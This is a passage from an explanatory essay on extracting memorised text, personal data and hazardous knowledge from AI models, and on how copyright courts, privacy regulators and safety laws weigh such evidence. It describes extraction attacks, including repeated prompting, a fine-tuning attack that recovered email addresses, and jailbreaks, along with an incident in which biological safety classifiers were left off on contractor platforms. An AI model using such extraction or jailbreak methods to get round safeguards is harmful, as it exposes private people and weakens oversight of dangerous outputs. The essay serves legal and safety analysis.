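Anthropic says it chose the cases because they were notable or new, not because they were typical, so they can't be used to estimate how often misuse occurs. The report also leaves out any attackers the company didn't detect. Anthropic says its safeguards on 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 were less strict and aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons. It considered those models too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but it can't say the same of its current models.

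A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

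A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging of flagged exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors and staff had typed, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming.

The small number of unexplained transcripts is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the classifiers were unnecessary. People paid to rate answers don't represent would-be attackers. A model given only the users' messages may also miss someone who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, and it can't assess whether the answers were useful. While the logging was off, Anthropic's usual monitoring would have shown no flagged exchanges on these platforms, however many there were.

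### Why the logs say little about personal data

The 20 million conversations are a poor source for measuring leaks of personal data, because OpenAI removed or masked personal details before handing them over. A phone number leaked by the chatbot should now look the same as one the user typed. To count leaks, a researcher would need the unredacted conversations, which would expose users' secrets. The researcher would then have to establish who each number belonged to and where the chatbot got it.

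Cases become public only when someone notices them, as when strangers kept contacting a Spanish engineer whose number chatbots had given out for local businesses. A person whose address reaches a stalker may never learn that a chatbot supplied it. Reported cases therefore show that such disclosures happen but can't be used to determine how often.

Even a complete log of 20 million conversations could contain no examples of a serious problem. If one conversation in ten million revealed a private person's address, a sample that size would contain two cases on average and have about a 14 percent chance of containing none.

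### The number that matters for each harm

Market harm depends mostly on the total amount of copying. More than a billion people use OpenAI's models each week, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. If each had one conversation a week and the rate in the sample still held, about 1,200 conversations a week would reproduce text from the publishers' articles. If each of those reproduced 43 words, the length of the longest news match OpenAI reports, the total would be about 50,000 words, or half a novel, in fragments spread over 1,200 people. Copying on this scale is unlikely to replace many subscriptions. The estimate leaves out summaries and paraphrases, which may also compete with the originals.

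An average across all users is a much poorer measure of the danger to one person. Almost no conversations concern any given private individual, so the average will be close to zero even if a chatbot gives out that individual's address whenever someone asks. The danger depends on how likely the chatbot is to give even one correct answer to a stalker who already has the person's name and keeps trying.

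Even a very long record without a known success offers limited reassurance when the possible harm is catastrophic. As with the bounties, finding nothing only puts an upper limit on the true rate. Even 133 million exchanges without any dangerous help would be compatible with a rate of one in 44 million, or more than 20 dangerous answers a week on a service with a billion weekly exchanges. Someone determined enough to collect the many answers that a weapon requires would also make far more attempts than an ordinary user. The effort skilled testers need to break the safeguards is therefore a better guide to this risk than the rate among people who never try to break them.

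## What courts and regulators make of the evidence

The same extraction experiment can matter in a copyright case, a privacy investigation and a review of a developer's safety measures, but the legal question differs. Copyright courts ask whether someone copied a protected work. Privacy regulators ask how easily an outsider could obtain a person's details. Safety laws mainly cover what a developer tested and reported, so they can apply before anyone has extracted anything.

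### Is the model itself a copy?

If courts decide that training is lawful, rightsholders' next best argument is that the model itself is an infringing copy, as TechnoLlama's *Persistence of memorization* explains. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that under US law a copy can infringe even if nobody ever sees it, unless a defence such as fair use applies. If courts accepted that argument, every download of an open-weight model would create another copy. A court could also order a model's destruction, which the *New York Times* has requested for OpenAI models that incorporate its work.

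In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions a week apart. In Munich, GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. The court held that the model had memorized the lyrics and that their presence in its parameters was a reproduction. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court accepted that this exception covers copies made to prepare the training data, but held that it doesn't cover the lyrics inside the model, because the model had copied them in full and not merely analyzed them. The decision is under appeal.

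Getty Images argued at the High Court in London that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The court disagreed because the model didn't store the photographs, according to Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem, because the courts considered different models and different evidence. The Munich judges could compare the lyrics with matching outputs. The London judgment cites evidence that a single training image has only a limited effect on a model's parameters. That is true of a typical image but not of one that appears many times in the training data, and researchers have extracted some training images from Stable Diffusion. A claim about a heavily repeated photograph, backed by a matching output, would have been a harder case.

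*Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, argues that the Munich court misread how machine learning works and mislabelled memorization as reproduction. The experiments support the court on the technical point, because a model that writes out a novel from its first six tokens must hold the text in some form. Experiments cannot settle whether that form legally counts as a reproduction.

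### A song on the 176th attempt

The same Munich chamber went further on July 31, 2026, in a case against Suno, whose software turns text prompts into songs, over the music of six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA prompted the software with the lyrics, the title and a style, and gave the court outputs with matching melodies. It had repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times, according to the legal publisher Conventus Law.

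The judges, much like researchers, considered whether the melody came from the prompt, from chance or from the model. GEMA's prompts contained lyrics but no music, and although lyrics affect where the stressed beats fall, the same words could fit entirely different tunes. The judges also ruled out chance and concluded that the melody came from the model. They accepted one matching output per song as enough evidence.

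Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the matches. The court answered that only a "steering" prompt, which pushes the model towards a particular result, would shift responsibility to the user. The court was right that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, because the probabilities stay the same, but each repetition adds another chance of a coincidental match. GEMA could have strengthened its evidence with a negative control, by entering the lyrics of songs written after Suno's training and checking how often the software produced the real tune. The court saw no need for an expert, since Suno had neither engaged with the studies in evidence nor offered another explanation.

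Suno also argued that its parameters couldn't hold even 1 percent of the training data. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog IPKat, similarly argues that language models can't store whole works. It cites an estimate of 3.6 bits of memorized information per parameter, or about 450 megabytes for a model with a billion parameters. But that is enough space for about 900 novels of half a megabyte each, and GEMA claimed only six songs. The post is more persuasive when it urges courts to demand repeatable, statistically robust evidence.

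The number of attempts didn't affect whether the model was a copy, because the court held that a reproduction doesn't have to be repeatable on demand. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which keeps only what people can hear. But the court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno let the public access the songs at a time of their choosing, because someone who may need 176 attempts can't do that. GEMA won instead under a broader right of communication to the public, for which it was enough that Suno held the songs ready for retrieval.

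The court added that if developers can't prevent memorization, the mining exception doesn't cover training on protected works at all. Since deduplication and the other known methods only reduce memorization, this reasoning could apply to nearly every large model trained on copyrighted works. Suno can still appeal.

### What the Advocate General left open

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the matter for all member states, but its first case on generative AI may not settle it. The Hungarian publisher Like Company complains that Google trained Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot repeated them. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave a non-binding opinion on November 3, 2026.

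Szpunar would leave the questions about training unanswered, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He still discusses training at length in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), including the trained model itself, but he describes the discussion as hypothetical and some of his views as provisional. If the judges follow his advice, EU law will still have no authoritative answer on whether a model is a copy. Two more Hungarian cases about generative AI are pending, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

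Szpunar considers training generally lawful under the mining exception. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists two conditions: developers must avoid obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and respect objections that publishers state in machine-readable form. This position is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view that unavoidable memorization takes training outside the exception.

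The part of the opinion that would decide the case concerns articles that Gemini fetches from the web while it answers. Fetching them involves no extraction from the model. Facts remain free to use, but a provider may infringe if its chatbot bypasses a paywall or follows an article's wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original.

Like Company's example probably fails this test. A user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep, but the article mentioned no such pool. The example is even weaker as evidence that Gemini was trained on the article, since Gemini could look the article up.

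### Copying as a question of effort

No US court has yet decided whether a model contains copies of the works it memorized. The US Copyright Office considers anything contained in a model's weights a copy, but Lemley and Cooper note that it cites no case to support this. They expect courts to ask instead how easily the work can be extracted. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits their article discusses, including the ones against Meta and Anthropic, but had no clients as of July 2026.

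Lemley and Cooper's prediction rests on the legal requirement that a copy be "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work for more than a moment. Microsoft Word contains every letter of *Hamlet* but isn't a copy of it, because users have to type the play themselves. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, produces the whole *Harry Potter* book every time it is prompted with a few words. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of that book but not of *Sandman Slim*, which their experiments couldn't extract.

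The difficult cases are works that appear only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. One reason to say that the model holds such a work is that it produces the text far more often than chance would allow. But if the work appears once in a thousand attempts, the model produces the other 999 outputs in the same way, and nobody would say that it stores all of them. Lemley and Cooper conclude that the law would probably treat such a work as created at the moment of output. Cooper and Grimmelmann had earlier considered the opposite view, that any chance of regurgitation, however small, makes the model a copy, but they required a probability high enough to rule out coincidence. Lemley and Cooper consider such a probability enough to show that the model memorized the work, but not that it contains a copy.

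A weakness of their test is that the effort needed to extract a passage depends on the tool. Beam search may find a passage on every run, while random sampling produces it only once in 1,000 attempts. The model would then contain a copy for someone who has the weights, but perhaps not for someone who can only use a chat window. The answer could also change years after the model's release, when researchers publish a better extraction method. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer may differ for every model and every work, and call this unsatisfying as policy.

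Some scholars object to the whole approach because the user supplies the prompt and often part of the text. They compare extraction to reconstructing an image from a brain scan, which holds information about the image but not the image itself. Lemley and Cooper reply that a separate system has to produce the image from a scan, whereas a language model generates the text itself. Their reply seems right when a six-token prompt yields a novel, but the objection is stronger when the prompt already contains half of the passage.

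### Do filters help the developer?

A filter can't remove a copy from a model, so it doesn't defeat the claim that won in Munich, but filtering has helped against other claims. In June 2025, a federal judge in California held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use. The judge assumed for the ruling that the model had retained compressed copies of the books. But the authors who sued didn't allege that any infringing text had reached users, and Anthropic ran software to prevent that. The judge wrote that the case would be different if users had seen infringing outputs. In the Suno case, the Munich court applied US law to the training and used that remark to distinguish *Bartz*, because Suno's users could receive the songs.

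Two days after *Bartz*, another judge of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. According to the evidence in that case, Llama would produce no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, even with prompts designed to extract them. Later measurements support this for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* but not for every plaintiff. The book experiments recovered about 10,000 words of an essay by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff, from Llama 3.1 70B, though by methods that few ordinary users would try. The judge ruled for Meta mainly because the plaintiffs had not shown harm to the market for their books, so the longer extract might not have changed the outcome.

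Lemley and Cooper suggest that filters might also help by making a copy legally trivial. US courts disregard trivial copying, and in deciding what is trivial they consider how noticeable the copied work is, for instance when a painting appears briefly in the background of a film. A copy that users can't practically get out of a chatbot might be trivial in the same sense. This would extend the existing doctrine, and the argument that copying is trivial usually fails even in ordinary cases. It also wouldn't help with open-weight models.

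Plaintiffs can also use a developer's filters as evidence against it. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025 the two sides settled part of the dispute through a stipulation, a formal agreement approved by the court, in which Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against lyrics and apply them to new models. The publishers later cited the guardrails as a sign that Anthropic knew its users were obtaining lyrics. A company can be liable for its users' infringement if it knew about the infringement and contributed to it. In October 2025 the judge allowed that claim to proceed, finding the allegation plausible without deciding whether Anthropic was liable.

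The publishers' inference is weaker than it sounds, because a company may install a filter either in response to infringement or to prevent it, and a working filter is evidence of fewer infringing outputs. Logs of blocked requests would be better evidence because they show what users asked for and how often. If courts gave much weight to the existence of guardrails alone, developers would have a reason not to build them.

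Szpunar's approach would avoid that incentive. According to Cornelißen, a chatbot's provider would be responsible if reuse of articles is part of its business model, or if it fails to take the precautions expected of a careful operator. A good filter would therefore count in the provider's favour, though Szpunar doesn't specify which precautions are enough. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for developers to install safeguards against infringing outputs, but it states that following the code doesn't amount to compliance with copyright law. The Munich court cited this point against Suno.

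The lawsuits against OpenAI in New York will test several of these arguments. In 2025 the court refused to dismiss claims that ChatGPT's outputs were too similar to the plaintiffs' works, and in the news case both sides have since asked for judgment without a trial. OpenAI argues fair use and points out that its expert found copied articles only 24 times in 20 million user conversations. The news publishers reply that the sample is incomplete and that the models do reproduce their journalism. Even if OpenAI is right about the sample, a low rate helps it mainly on market harm, and much less on whether the model holds a copy.

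### When does a model contain personal data?

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about a person whom someone could identify by means "reasonably likely" to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Whether information counts as personal data therefore depends partly on how much effort an attacker would need to identify the person.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this idea to AI models in December 2024. A developer can treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider what both the developer and other people could do, whether the model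 is public or confined to one company, and how well it resists known attacks, including regurgitation and reconstruction.

The developer has to document all this. If the documents don't show that it took effective measures, a regulator may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule without extracting any personal data from the model. A low average leak rate isn't enough to satisfy the test, because the risk must be insignificant for each person. The developer would also need to try attacks other than chat prompts. The fine-tuning attack on Enron addresses, for example, recovered details that the models no longer gave when asked.

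Hamburg's data protection commissioner had taken a different position in July 2024, arguing that a language model stores no personal data because it contains only fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them. In the commissioner's view, extraction attacks don't change this if they take disproportionate effort. The GDPR would still apply to the training data and to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, so people could complain about a wrong answer but couldn't demand changes to the model.

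The Hamburg view is hard to reconcile with experiments in which GPT-2 output a private person's complete contact details or Pythia completed email addresses exactly. It is much more consistent with the results of attacks that start from a name, which found the right phone number in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. The Board's case-by-case test can account for both results, but it leaves developers unsure how low a risk must be to count as insignificant.

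In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the same data can be personal for an organization that can identify the people it describes and not for one that can't. The case concerned survey comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy with codes in place of names, and did not involve AI. If regulators applied the reasoning to models, a model might contain personal data for the developer, which has the training set, but not for a customer with no realistic way to extract any.

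### What developers must test for hazardous knowledge

The main laws on hazardous knowledge require developers to assess the risk and report on it. These duties don't depend on whether a model "contains" the knowledge, so there is no comparable dispute over that question.

The EU's AI Act requires this for the most capable general-purpose models, and the safety chapter of the code of practice sets out one way to comply. Developers who sign the code must assess, among other things, whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suitable methods include question sets, red-teaming and uplift studies with human participants. Testers should try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as realistic attackers would, and safeguards should withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Developers send the results to the European Commission's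 AI Office and must also report serious incidents to it, the most serious within two days.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific about tests. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will impose similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

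SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. Like an uplift study, the definition counts only what the model adds, but the exclusion depends on whether the information is available elsewhere, not on what people can do with it. A model could help a novice a great deal by finding the right source and explaining it, without revealing anything unpublished.

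A developer can violate SB 53 by failing to publish its framework, follow it or report an incident, but not merely because someone jailbreaks its model.

### Who has to prove what

| | Copyright | Personal data (EU) | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | The rightsholder proves copying, and the developer proves fair use or another exception | The developer documents that extraction is very unlikely | The developer documents its tests and safeguards |
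| Is a successful extraction needed? | In practice yes, if the claim is about the model or its outputs | No | No |
| Does the attacker's effort matter? | Not for whether a model is a copy in Munich, but probably a great deal in the US | Yes, it is part of the definition of personal data | Yes in the EU code, which expects tests to match realistic attackers |

The burden of proof in copyright cases can shift during a trial. Once GEMA had shown that open-ended prompts produced matching melodies, Suno had to offer a convincing alternative explanation. To rely on fair use, it also had to disprove harm to the market.

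Because of these differences, the same leak rate can lead to different outcomes. Suppose a model gives out protected content once in 1,000 attempts. If the content is a passage from a novel, a US court that follows Lemley and Cooper might find no copy in the model, while the Munich court might find one on the basis of a single match. If it is a private phone number, a program can cheaply send 1,000 prompts and have about a 63 percent chance of obtaining the number at least once. A stalker would still have to pick it out from the wrong answers, but a European regulator could hardly call the risk insignificant. For dangerous technical help, neither the EU code nor SB 53 sets a maximum rate. Developers judge the result against thresholds they have largely written themselves, so two companies with the same result could make opposite decisions about releasing a model and both comply with SB 53.
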